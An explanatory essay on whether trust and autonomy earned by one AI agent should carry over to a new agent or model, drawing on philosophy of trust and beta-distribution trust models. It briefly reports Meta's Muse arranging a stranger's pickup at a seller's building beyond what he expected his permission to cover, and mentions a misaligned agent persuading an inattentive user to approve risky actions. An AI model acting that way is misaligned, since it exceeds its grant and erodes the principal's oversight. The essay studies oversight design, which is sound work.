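# Should Trust Earned by One AI Agent Transfer to a New One?

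## What does it mean for an AI agent to have earned trust?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or changing files, as well as answering questions. People usually watch a new agent closely and let it work with fewer checks as it proves reliable. When they install another agent, or the developer replaces the model inside the old one, they have to decide how much of that freedom to give the new agent or model from the start.

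A user has an agent that handles her email. For the first few weeks, it drafted every message and asked before sending. She read the drafts, corrected a few, and eventually noticed that she was approving the routine ones, such as confirming a meeting or acknowledging a document, without changes. She let the agent send those without asking, but it still asks before sending anything unusual. Now she installs a second agent to handle invoices. It will read incoming bills, draft outgoing invoices, and remind customers whose payments are late. Does it have to ask before every message, as the first one did?

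Many people now face a choice like hers. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Their main rival, Meta's Muse, has a free tier.

### Trust, and what it rests on

The user in the example is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that can give or withdraw its permissions. *Autonomy* is how much an agent may do without a person approving each step. The email agent's autonomy rose on the day its user stopped approving routine replies, although the software was no more capable than the day before. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) bases its whole account on this distinction between autonomy and capability. A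 very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs in the background all day unwatched.

*Trust* is a principal's willingness to rely on a particular agent for a particular kind of action, with less checking. *Trustworthiness* is how reliable the agent actually is, whatever anyone believes about it. A principal can trust an agent more or less than its reliability warrants. The email agent may have a flaw that appears only when a customer writes in Portuguese, which has not happened yet. If so, the user trusts it more than she should. The invoice agent may be excellent, but on its first morning she has no reason of her own to think so.

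An agent has earned trust to the extent that the trust rests on a *track record*, meaning the recorded outcomes of the agent's past actions for one principal. People often trust agents without such a record. *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (Riley, 2026) describes how millions of people took up OpenClaw, an assistant that users run themselves and that needs deep access to their messages and files to be of much use. They gave it access first and found out afterwards what it did with that access. An agent may also act alone because of its default settings. According to Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, Muse's default permission option prompts the user for only some actions. Seeing an agent act alone is therefore weak evidence that it has earned the right to do so.

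A long record of approvals can also be weaker evidence than it looks. An approval is evidence about the agent only if the user would have noticed a bad draft, so if she clicked "approve" two hundred times without reading, she has learned very little. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem for agents that ask for approval only occasionally. They add a worse case, in which a misaligned agent (one with aims contrary to its user's) gradually persuades an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

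An agent's *reputation* is what other people's experience with it, or with similar agents, suggests about it. The invoice agent may have praise from a thousand small businesses and still have no track record with this user.

A *grant* is a principal's explicit decision to permit an agent certain actions, with a scope and a way to revoke it. The user made a grant when she let the email agent send routine replies, and she did so because she trusted it. Trust and grants often occur separately, though. She might trust the agent completely and still approve each message because she likes to know what goes out under her name, or she might let it do everything because she is busy, without trusting it.

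A grant covers one or more *action classes*, kinds of action that a principal judges separately. Drafting an email is one class and sending it is another, since a bad draft wastes a minute and a bad message may lose a customer. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* makes the same distinction, and a similar one for money, where a $100 budget for a coffee maker limits what the agent may propose but does not authorise it to buy one.

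### How people hand over autonomy

The most cautious arrangement is for the user to approve each action, so the agent prepares a message, shows it to the user and waits. Tom's Guide recommends that users approve the exact wording and the recipients, and tell the agent that approving one message doesn't give it permission to send later ones. Under that rule, the agent can build up a track record for years without gaining any autonomy, because the user has never given it more permission on the basis of that record.

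A standing permission, such as the email agent's for routine replies, covers a whole class of actions in advance, but the user and the software may apply different limits to that class. In late September 2026 a Toronto seller, Matt Robb, had a standing setting on Facebook Marketplace that let Muse answer messages from buyers. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Muse arranged for a buyer to collect a keyboard at Robb's building without Robb's knowledge. Robb had expected another request for approval before any visit. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left with nothing. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* adds that an automated message told the buyer "Yep, I'm here!" while Robb was out, and attributes the problem to a gap between permission for a task and approval of each action within it. That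 diagnosis is plausible but not certain, since Robb's screenshots do not show why Muse treated the pickup as covered. Robb meant to permit replies to buyers and would have considered inviting a stranger to the door a different class of action.

With automatic approval, software decides instead of the person. Actions that fit a rule or pass a check go ahead, and the rest wait for a human. Products mix all of these. Dots use app permissions, Custom Rules in which users set what a Dot may do independently, and a feature called Auto-review. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) mentions a separate check before a Dot acts. Users cannot change some limits. When a Dot looks for useful updates that nobody requested, it can read connected sources and save private notes, but it cannot message other people or change content through a connected app. Custom Rules cannot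 override that restriction, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* explains. So an agent has whatever autonomy its principal has granted, within the limits the developer has set.

Many users move from the first arrangement towards the others as they gain experience, a pattern that Anthropic has studied among its own users.

### Five levels of autonomy

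Feng and colleagues sort agents by the role that is left for the user. Their scale has five levels.

| Level | The user is | What the user does | Applied to email |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | an operator | Plans and directs the work, calls on the agent for help, and approves any action it suggests | The user writes; the agent summarises a long thread when asked |
| L2 | a collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, edits its work freely, and can take over at any point | The two divide the inbox, and the user rewrites drafts as she likes |
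| L3 | a consultant | Gives feedback, preferences and direction while the agent leads; can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over | The agent works through the inbox and asks how firm to be with a difficult client |
| L4 | an approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password, or wants to take a consequential action | The agent sends by itself, except for the kinds of message the user has listed |
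| L5 | an observer | Reads the activity logs, and has an emergency off switch and no other control | The agent runs the mailbox |

In mid-2025 Feng and colleagues placed the coding agent Devin at L4 and The AI Scientist, a system that automates research, at L5.

At L4 the user is called an "approver", but the agent needs approval only in exceptional cases. In its first weeks the email agent needed approval for every message. It could send nothing until its user had read and perhaps rewritten the draft, which puts it at L1 or L2. It reached roughly L4 when it began to send routine replies on its own. Even for those replies it is not at L5, because the user can still step in and change how it answers.

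Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure an agent's level. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, they let a user approve and reject actions, then offer advice, and so on until it succeeds. The least help it needs to succeed determines its level. This is slightly at odds with the claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since what an agent can manage without help looks very much like a capability. The test also leaves out the individual principal, since an agent could pass at L5 in the laboratory before it has earned any trust from the user with the invoices.

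*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels above, traces numbered levels of automation back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The same label can mean different things in different scales. In one scale that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews, "consultant" is the AI's role at level 2, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is the human's role at level 3.

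*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scale that fits the email example more closely, because it separates whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently it may carry it out. At A0 an agent only observes. At A1 it analyses and recommends, at A2 it acts after a human approves, and at A3 it acts alone within set bounds. At A4 it may also delegate some of its authority to other agents. On this scale the email agent has moved from A2 to A3 for routine replies and stayed at A2 for everything else, a difference that a single number for the whole agent would not show.

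### What counts as a new agent

The invoice agent is plainly a different agent from the email agent. Other newcomers are harder to recognise, partly because an agent is more than its model. It also includes the *harness*, the software around the model: its instructions, tools, memory and checks. The phrase "a new agent" can cover any of these cases:

- Another copy of the same agent. The user sets up a second instance of her email agent, with the same model and harness, for a second mailbox.
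- A new model in the old harness. The name, the instructions and the connected accounts stay as they were, and a different model now writes the replies.
- A different agent from the same developer. The invoice agent is one of these if the company behind the email agent also made it.
- An agent from another developer, which may share nothing with the email agent except the user.
- A sub-agent that an already trusted agent starts. The email agent might launch a helper to search ten years of correspondence, and the user may never learn that the helper existed.

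Dots are a real example of several of these. Forlini reports that in November 2026, OpenAI began routing some of their tasks to models that use less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, its top model at the time. A user who was used to a Dot running on one model then had some of the work done by another, without installing anything. Dots can also assign tasks to sub-agents, according to Mint's *OpenAI Dots vs Meta Muse*. Each user has one primary Dot for now, but OpenAI has previewed specialist Dots and several Dots working together, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026).

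Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply only to a given model, set of prompts, set of tools and working environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to reapply, though a minor update could go through a quicker review.

### Three starting policies

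Under a *fresh start*, a new agent begins with the least autonomy and earns the rest itself. The invoice agent asks before sending every message, even a two-line acknowledgement like the ones the email agent has been sending without asking for months.

Under *full transfer*, a new agent starts with all the autonomy its predecessor had. The invoice agent can therefore send routine messages on its own from the first day. The policy doesn't let it pay bills on its own, because the email agent was never allowed to.

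Under *partial transfer*, the earlier agent's record counts partly toward trust in the new one. If the user read a hundred drafts before she let the email agent send routine replies, she might read thirty from the invoice agent before doing the same.

All three options determine only how much autonomy an agent starts with. The user can extend or withdraw autonomy later as the invoice agent builds its own record. She can also choose a different option for each class of action, such as full transfer for acknowledging receipts and a fresh start for anything that moves money.

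A new agent sometimes has access to a user's accounts before she has decided whether to trust it. ChatGPT, Dots and OpenAI's coding tool Codex share one set of permissions for connected apps, according to Search Engine Journal, so a user's first Dot can already reach accounts she once connected for something else.

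## Is trust always trust in one particular agent?

Philosophers have several accounts of trust, nearly all written with people in mind. On most of them, trust is a relation between a particular truster and a particular trusted party. People who favour a fresh start for every new agent can argue from this that the user's trust in her email agent is trust in that agent and no other, so the invoice agent must earn its own, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the premise.

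### Who trusts whom, and with what

Most philosophers treat trust as a three-part relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes the political scientist Russell Hardin's formula, "A trusts B to do X", from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of someone who might trust a neighbour to water a plant during the holidays but not to look after a daughter. For an AI agent, X should be a class of actions. The user trusts her email agent to acknowledge documents but not yet to answer a complaint.

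Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), puts a valued thing in the third place instead of an action, so that A trusts B with something A cares about. The user trusts the email agent with her correspondence and, through it, her standing among her customers. Baier's version gives B some discretion over how to look after the thing, within limits that B must recognise. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple, and paints it, has acted untrustworthily, however kind the motive. Muse made much the same mistake when it invited a buyer to Matt Robb's building. Baier thinks that normal people can pick up the cues that mark such limits, but no one can assume that an agent can.

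B need not be a single agent, either. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) treats trust as a judgement that depends on context. It distinguishes between a developer relying on a coding agent, an agent relying on another agent's output, and an organisation relying on a whole system.

### What the truster counts on

Philosophers disagree more about why A can expect B to do X. Hardin's answer is *encapsulated interest*. *Internet Capital* (Hardin, 2004) describes two people who regularly do things for each other. If B wants the relationship to continue, B has a reason to take A's interests into account, and A trusts B because B has this reason. For example, a bookkeeper who wants to keep a client checks the figures twice.

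The Stanford Encyclopedia objects with the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he enjoys fantasising about them. He wants them to stay, so he looks after most of their interests, but he can ignore their interest in not being objectified as long as they don't find out. He is reliable, but few people would call him trustworthy.

Baier holds that trusting someone means counting on their good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had never depended on his good will towards them. Critics reply that people often trust strangers without presuming good will.

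Katherine Hawley defines trust in terms of commitment, without reference to motives. On her 2014 definition, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it (quoted in D'Cruz, *Trust and Distrust*, 2020). Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers. If she finishes her lunch one day, she owes you no apology. But suppose the two of you eat together regularly, and she has told you her plans for tomorrow's lunch and heard how much you look forward to it. If she then brings nothing, you may reasonably feel betrayed. A commitment in Hawley's sense can be quite informal, so your colleague need not have said "I promise".

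Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton (2017) reject the three-place starting point. They argue that nobody explains Antony's love for Cleopatra as loving her *for* something, and that trust may be like love and friendship in this way. The basic form would then be "A trusts B", with no task attached. Faulkner (2015), in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, supports them with the example of an infant who trusts its mother without any thought of what it trusts her to do. Faulkner goes further and also counts "A is trusting", with no particular B, as basic.

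Hawley can answer that trusting someone in general just means relying on her to meet whatever commitments she has. In *Trust within Limits*, D'Cruz takes an intermediate position, that the basic form of trust is trust in a person within some domain. This view seems to fit the email agent best, since its user neither trusts it with everything nor decides separately about each message.

### Trust and mere reliance

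Baier and Hawley both distinguish trust from mere reliance, since people also rely on shelves and the weather. Someone whose shelf collapses has no reason to feel betrayed by it. Hardin's critics object that his account of trust as encapsulated interest describes only reliability, and so misses this difference.

AI researchers usually make another distinction, between trust and reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that in their studies, trust generally means a user's attitude, while reliance means behaviour such as accepting or rejecting advice. The two do not always match. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports on students who relied heavily on AI that they did not trust much. They called it terrible at maths but still used it at two in the morning, when no human expert was available.

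A principal's willingness to rely on an agent with less checking is a less demanding notion than trust as Baier or Hawley describes it. It is close to what Faulkner elsewhere calls *predictive trust*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as reliance plus a belief that the other party will take care of things. When predictive trust goes wrong, disappointment is appropriate, but there is no betrayal. Many philosophers also link trust to less checking, holding that heavily monitoring someone leaves little room for trust.

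### Is the trust really in the company?

Bryson (2018) argues in *AI & Global Governance* that nobody can trust an AI system. In Bryson's view, trust is a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do, and software is not a peer. Bryson also argues that people shouldn't need to trust AI, because developers can build it so that others know how likely it is to perform its task and can hold the humans behind it accountable when it causes damage. Bryson cites driverless cars, saying that after every fatal crash up to that time, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted as it did.

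Barrett-Taylor and Byrne take a similar view in *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, using the example of a parachute. Its user relies on the parachute but trusts the people who made, packed and maintained it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) adds the moral concern that people who direct their trust at the machine may overlook what developers, deployers and lawmakers owe them.

One reply is that trust does not require a peer. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Jones thought that trust requires something with a will, but counted firms and government bodies as having one. Those are probably the artificial agents Jones had in mind, so the remark is compatible with trust in AI but does not settle whether AI can be trusted. Predictive trust avoids the problem because the trusted party does not need a will. Bryson could call that reliance,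 but then the dispute is mostly about a word, and the user still has to decide how many drafts to read.

Moving the trust to the company may not help as much as Bryson hopes. *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) reports that Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. If Hawley was right, a developer, too, is something people can rely on but not trust. A developer can also be accountable for an agent that is unreliable, so a user with a good claim against the developer may still lose the customer.

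Bryson's view is a problem for the argument that trust should start afresh with a new agent because trust is relational. If the user's trust was in the developer all along, a new model from the same developer doesn't begin a new relationship. This supports transferring trust between one company's products, but not to another company's. Even within one company the support is limited, because an honest and careful developer can still release a model that is worse at handling invoices.

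### "Trust is relational, so a new agent must earn it"

This argument conflates two claims. The first, that trusting B is not the same as trusting C, is true by definition. However much the user trusts the email agent, she doesn't trust the invoice agent until she has formed some attitude to it.

The other claim, that experience with B gives her no reason to trust C, is about evidence and does not follow from the definition. A patient who has had three careful dentists at the same practice does not yet trust a fourth she has never met, but she has some reason to expect that the fourth will be careful too.

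If the inference were sound, it would also undermine her trust in the email agent. Trust involves a particular action as well as a particular agent, so trusting the agent to confirm Tuesday's meeting and trusting it to confirm Thursday's are different relations. If evidence could not carry over between different relations, success on Tuesday would give her no reason to expect success on Thursday. Every track record consists of actions other than the one in question, so anyone who learns from a track record has accepted that evidence can carry over from one trust relation to another. The remaining question is how far it can carry over.

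The philosophers who popularized the relational account do not say that each party must earn trust separately either. Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, calls close, repeated dealings only one source of the knowledge people use to decide whom to trust. Hardin later mentions another, certification by a third party, such as a neighbour who recommends a plumber. Whether such a recommendation still counts after passing through several people is a further problem. People also trust strangers who have done nothing to earn it. Baier points out that people ask strangers for directions in foreign cities and fall asleep beside them on trains.

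A defender could improve the argument by saying that the email agent's good record came from something the invoice agent lacks. On Hardin's account, a trusted party treats the truster well because it values their relationship, and a newcomer has no relationship to value yet. D'Cruz adds a related point, that a record loses its force when the truster learns that the trusted party had no feasible option except to be reliable. If the email agent has never misused the user's money because it had no access to her bank account, its clean record is no reason to give the invoice agent access.

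These are good reasons for caution, but they depend on why the email agent did well and how closely the invoice agent resembles it. Both vary from case to case, and how much the old record should then count is partly a statistical question, so we can't settle any of this just by noting that trust is a relation.

### What a successor would have to share

On Hardin's account, we should look for a shared incentive. An email agent probably doesn't value its relationship with its user as a bookkeeper might, but its developer presumably wants to keep her subscription. If the same developer makes the invoice agent, that incentive applies to both agents. A rival company that made the invoice agent would also want to keep its subscribers, so the incentive can exist without a shared developer.

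Such an incentive protects the employer's interests only where neglecting them would make her leave. She would hear quickly about a rude email, but if the invoice agent steered her customers towards a payment service that paid the developer a commission, she might not find out for a year. The same company with the same incentive can therefore deserve less trust for one kind of action than for another.

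Hawley's account focuses on commitments. A developer's published terms may bind it for all its agents, present and future. Arrangements with one user are more easily lost when a new agent takes over. Suppose the email agent had agreed to show her every message to a former business partner before sending it. The invoice agent can take over that commitment, but somebody has to pass it on, just as somebody has to tell a new account manager about a predecessor's promises. An agent can also be committed to a task without being competent at it. D'Cruz imagines a nephew, fresh from law school, who is fervently committed to representing his uncle or aunt in a difficult case but is too inexperienced to do it. Similarly, the invoice agent could take on all the email agent's commitments and still get the sales tax wrong.

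Good will is harder to apply to AI agents. If a developer trains the same character into successive models, a later model may share whatever corresponded to good will in the first, if anything did. Baier's account is more useful where it considers what is being entrusted. The email agent looked after correspondence, and the invoice agent will look after money as well as correspondence, so even if the two agents were identical, the user would still have to decide whether to trust the new one with money.

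Domenicucci and Holton's view is the least favorable to transfer. Antony would not love another woman merely because she resembled Cleopatra, and if trust is like love, a user cannot simply move her trust to a similar agent. She can still learn from the similarity, as people do when they warm quickly to a friend's sister. Faulkner's one-place trust is more favorable to a new agent, since a trusting person expects good things of newcomers before they have done anything.

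Distrust may transfer more easily than trust. D'Cruz argues that doubts about someone's competence can stay within one domain, while doubts about their goodwill tend to spread across many. D'Cruz is writing about a single person, but something similar seems likely for agents with a common developer. If the email agent got time zones wrong, its user would have little reason to worry about the invoice agent's arithmetic, but if it hid a mistake from her, she would have reason to watch both agents.

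### What the user can copy

The user can copy part of what has built up between her and the email agent to the invoice agent. The email agent has notes on how she signs her messages, which customers need a gentle tone and which pay late. With those notes, the invoice agent would make fewer mistakes from the start. That would make it more competent, and almost every account of trust requires competence.

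She cannot copy the history of having kept faith with her. For months the email agent was free to send routine replies and sent none that she would have stopped. She can give the invoice agent the complete log, but it will still be a log of what another agent did. (If she had only changed the model inside the email agent, it would be harder to say whose history it was.)

How much someone loses by switching to a new agent depends on the kind of trust she had in the old one. For predictive trust, a history matters only as evidence, so she would lose nothing if she could be certain that the new agent would behave identically. Between people, a shared history also gives both of them something to lose. It is not clear that an AI agent has anything to lose in that sense, so for most decisions about autonomy, its history probably matters only as evidence.

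Some of what she has learned is about the email agent's weaknesses. She knows it muddles time zones, so she checks those first and skims the rest. That habit may be useless or even harmful with an agent that gets totals wrong.

Copied notes can also contain permissions. In the email agent's notes, "She does not want to be asked about routine messages" records a permission she gave that agent, even though it reads like a preference, such as how she likes to sign off. If the invoice agent acts on the same line, it will be sending messages without having been given that permission.

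## How can trust be modelled separately for each relationship?

If an agent's history matters to its user only as evidence, the user can reduce it to counts of how many times the agent did well and how many times it did badly. A model can account for the relational side of trust by keeping separate counts for each combination of principal, agent and action class. The email agent then has one record for routine replies and another for answers to complaints, and the invoice agent starts with blank records of its own.

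### Counting successes and failures

Suppose the email agent has a fixed probability of writing an acceptable routine reply. The user doesn't know this probability, but she finds some values more plausible than others. A *beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b), describes such a belief as a curve over the values between 0 and 1, and the numbers a and b set its shape. What she believes before she has seen the agent work is her *prior*. If her prior is Beta(a, b) and she then sees s successes and f failures, her new belief is

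Beta(a + s, b + f), with mean (a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

Updating is therefore addition, and the mean is the probability that the next reply will be acceptable. The prior works like a few successes and failures counted in advance. Beta(1, 1) treats every level of reliability as equally likely, while Beta(2, 2) slightly favours middling levels. Larger numbers make the prior harder to shift. A user might choose the numbers based on what she knows about other agents.

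The mean alone can mislead because it doesn't show how much evidence the user has. With either of those priors, one success in two attempts and a hundred successes in two hundred both give a mean of 0.5, but the curve is much narrower in the second case. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains the agent's true reliability with 95% probability, if the model's assumptions hold.

People seem to judge kinds of action separately. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 participants used one agent, OpenClaw, for five tasks, and their trust in it differed from task to task. Email drafting was the only task on which their wish to approve the agent's actions clearly exceeded their trust. The sample is small, but the email agent's user makes a similar distinction. There is also a reason to model principals separately. *TIP* (2023), a model for teams of several people and robots, gives each pair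 of truster and trusted its own beta distribution and its own sensitivity to success and failure, so two people can watch the same robot and come to trust it to different degrees.

Splitting a trust record leaves less evidence in each new one. If the invoice agent writes one reminder a week, its user will need ten weeks to collect ten observations, and by then she may have lost patience and stopped reading the reminders.

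### From Marsh's thesis to the beta reputation system

Researchers separated trust by kind of action before they used counting to model it. In *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) distinguished an agent's basic readiness to trust, its general trust in another agent, and its trust in that agent in a particular situation. For example, Marsh would trust a brother to drive to the airport, but not to fly the plane. Trust values range from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excluded +1 because complete trust would be blind, which would mean no longer considering the other party at all.

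Marsh calculated how far agent x trusts agent y in a situation by multiplying three numbers: what x stands to gain, how important the situation is to x, and x's general trust in y, estimated from similar past situations. An optimist uses the highest past value for this estimate, a pessimist the lowest, and a realist the average. x cooperates if the product exceeds a threshold, which rises with the perceived risk and falls with y's perceived competence.

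Marsh acknowledged the formula's oddities. For example, a harmful situation and a distrusted partner both have negative values, which multiply to a positive number that counts as trust. A more practical difficulty is that the email agent's user would have to estimate most of the numbers herself. The formula doesn't include a rule for how many good replies should raise her trust from 0.4 to 0.5.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed a counting rule for strangers trading online. Each seller starts at Beta(1, 1), so a seller with seven good outcomes and one bad one has Beta(8, 2) and a mean of 0.8. A partly satisfactory sale can add half a point to each count. They also insist that a reputation always exists in somebody's eyes and is never objective, yet their system pools many buyers' ratings into one score for each seller. A record for each relationship uses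 the same arithmetic without the pooling and brings back Marsh's situations as action classes.

Researchers still use the same arithmetic for AI. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for studying whether people trust AI systems to the right degree, applies a beta distribution to a user's acceptances and rejections of a system's output. It takes the user's initial trust from a questionnaire and, oddly, people who worry more about privacy start with a higher score.

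### A worked case: the Trust Graduation Protocol

*Trust Graduation Protocol*, a recent scheme from gomission.ai, applies all this to agents like the one that handles email. Under it, an agent earns autonomy with one principal, in one class of action, through one history of observed evidence. The required classes include composing a draft, sending internal email, sending external email and posting in public. The evidence consists of the principal's decisions and real outcomes, under eight labels that run from "sent" and "approved" through "minor_edit" and "heavy_rewrite" to "rejected" and "dropped". The number of drafts an agent produces, its confidence in them and its success in other workspaces don't count.

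The prior is Beta(2, 2). The system reports that more evidence is needed if there are fewer than 10 samples or the credible interval is wider than 0.35. The table shows the result of this rule for several records, using 95% intervals and counting each approval as a success and each rejection as a failure.

| Approvals | Rejections | Belief | Mean | 95% interval | Width | Enough evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
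| 0 | 0 | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.91 | 0.81 | No |
| 9 | 1 | Beta(11, 3) | 0.79 | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.40 | No |
| 10 | 0 | Beta(12, 2) | 0.86 | 0.64 to 0.98 | 0.34 | Yes |
| 18 | 2 | Beta(20, 4) | 0.83 | 0.66 to 0.95 | 0.29 | Yes |
| 20 | 20 | Beta(22, 22) | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.29 | Yes |

Nine approvals and one rejection meet the minimum of ten samples, but the interval is still too wide. Three more approvals in a row would narrow it enough. Eighteen approvals and two rejections pass comfortably, with the same 90% approval rate. An agent whose user rejects half its work can also pass, because the rule concerns only how much the user has learned about the agent, even if she has learned that it is bad.

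An action class then falls into one of four tiers. In "gated", the agent prepares work and presents it for approval. In "supervised", it may be allowed some narrow internal actions, and in "auto_capped", it can take internal actions up to an explicit limit. A pattern of violations or rejections moves the class to "review", where all side effects stop.

Actions with outside effects, such as external email, public posts and payments, never rise above "gated" automatically. The system may report that an agent looks ready, but it must not "quietly convert reliability into permission", so the principal has to grant permission explicitly. The email agent's routine replies go to customers, so under this protocol its eighteen approvals would not have let it send them until its user decided to allow it.

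Whether a mean of 0.83 is high enough for her to let the agent send messages alone depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose she needs a minute to read a draft and always spots a bad one, but needs an hour to put right a bad message that has been sent. Letting the agent send alone then saves her time only if fewer than one message in sixty is bad, which means a reliability above about 0.98. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for systems of autonomous agents, gives 0.98 as an example of the mean an agent must exceed before promotion, calculated over its latest 100 operations. If the count starts from Beta(1, 1), the agent can fail at most once in those 100 operations and still qualify.

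### Giving old evidence less weight

The basic model assumes that an agent's reliability never changes, so a failure last year counts as much as one this morning. But AWS, Amazon's cloud division, points out that a prompt change or model update can make an accurate AI agent unreliable from one day to the next. Jøsang and Ismail account for change with a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1. Whenever a new observation arrives, they multiply all the earlier counts by this factor.

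ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, show how much forgetting changes the estimate. After five successes and then one failure, the chance of another success is still 0.75 under the plain model with a Beta(1, 1) prior. With a forgetting factor of 0.5, it is just under one half.

Discounting old observations permanently limits certainty. With a factor of 0.9, the weights of all past observations can never add up to more than ten. (ElSalamouny and colleagues put the ceiling at about eight observations, but their own formula gives ten.) If an agent starts from Beta(2, 2) and receives a thousand approvals, they end up counting as ten. If the user then rejects one draft, the approvals count as nine and the rejection as one. This gives Beta(11, 3), practically the same belief as after nine approvals and one rejection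 in all, so the agent would again need more evidence.

ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that forgetting is a mistake if the agent's behaviour is constant but can help if it switches between states. A user who knows when a model was updated could also discount the older counts once, on that date, and let the newer ones accumulate normally. However, Taylor, Barakat and colleagues note in *Reputation assessment*, a review of such models, that an old interaction in the same context can be more informative than a recent one in a different context. For example, how an agent handled last December's year-end invoices may be the best evidence of how it will handle this December's.

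### Counting failures and serious cases more heavily

People tend to lose trust faster than they gain it. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, accounted for this in the beta model by adding one amount, w_s, for each success and another, w_f, for each failure. They tested the model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. It predicted those reports with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) gives weights of 3.79 for a success and 4.54 for a failure.

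Those models describe how people's trust moves. As a rule for estimating how reliable an agent is, unequal weights produce a lasting error. Guo and Yang show that for an agent with true reliability r, the estimate settles at

r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f).

If failures count double, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time ends up with an estimate of 0.82. More evidence only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

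*SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a shared memory system for AI agents, also makes trust harder to gain than to lose, but without a beta distribution. Every agent starts with a score of 1.0. Good signals add between 0.01 and 0.02, bad ones subtract between 0.02 and 0.03, and the system blocks an agent from writing or deleting once its score falls below 0.3. Each signal also moves the score less as an agent's history grows. By the system's formula, a new agent would be blocked after about 27 pieces of flagged content in a row, while one with a thousand earlier signals and a score still at 1.0 would be blocked after about 290. This is the opposite of the problem with forgetting, because a long good record protects an agent that has gone wrong.

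The plain beta model ignores the order and timing of events, so two rejections on one morning count the same as two rejections six months apart. AI agents that work in teams apparently treat them differently. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how much less an agent checked a teammate with a good record. For the more capable models, checking fell by roughly 60–85%. Failures close together did more lasting damage to that trust than the same number spread out. This makes some sense, since failures close together suggest that something has changed.

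Jøsang and Ismail give more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that a seller can't build a reputation on trivial sales. They mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings from honest sales and from praising each other.

Weighting by value makes such a scheme more expensive, but it also creates false certainty. If the user gives a reminder about a very large invoice ten times the normal weight and approves it, a Beta(2, 2) prior becomes Beta(12, 2), exactly as after ten ordinary approvals, and the interval is narrow enough to pass. She has read one draft. (The separate minimum of ten samples would catch this case.)

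Marsh's threshold is a better place to account for severity. The user can count every outcome once, so that the estimate isn't skewed, and require a higher estimate where mistakes are more serious. This addresses most of the reasons for counting failures double, and it is easier to follow. In a later textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *And so, to Calculations*, Marsh complains that trust models have become indecipherable to anyone without a doctorate in mathematics.

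### Four sources of trust, kept apart

Everything so far relies on the user's own observations, and she has none of the invoice agent. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) addresses this with a model named FIRE, which calculates a separate value from each of four kinds of information.

- *Interaction trust* comes from direct experience. For the invoice agent it is empty at first.
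- *Role-based trust* comes from rules about relationships. A user might have a rule that products from the email agent's developer are usually careful with customer data.
- *Witness reputation* comes from other people's experience, which the user has to go and collect, perhaps from other small businesses.
- *Certified reputation* comes from references that the agent itself stores and presents, like those of a job applicant.

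Each value is a weighted average of ratings between −1 and +1. For the three sources that use past ratings, a rating loses weight with elapsed time rather than with later observations, so it might lose half its weight in five days even if the agent has done nothing since. Each value also has a reliability score, which rises with the total weight of the ratings and falls when they disagree. FIRE then combines the four values, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. At first the invoice agent's total would come entirely from rules, witnesses and references, and the user's own experience would gain influence as it accumulated.

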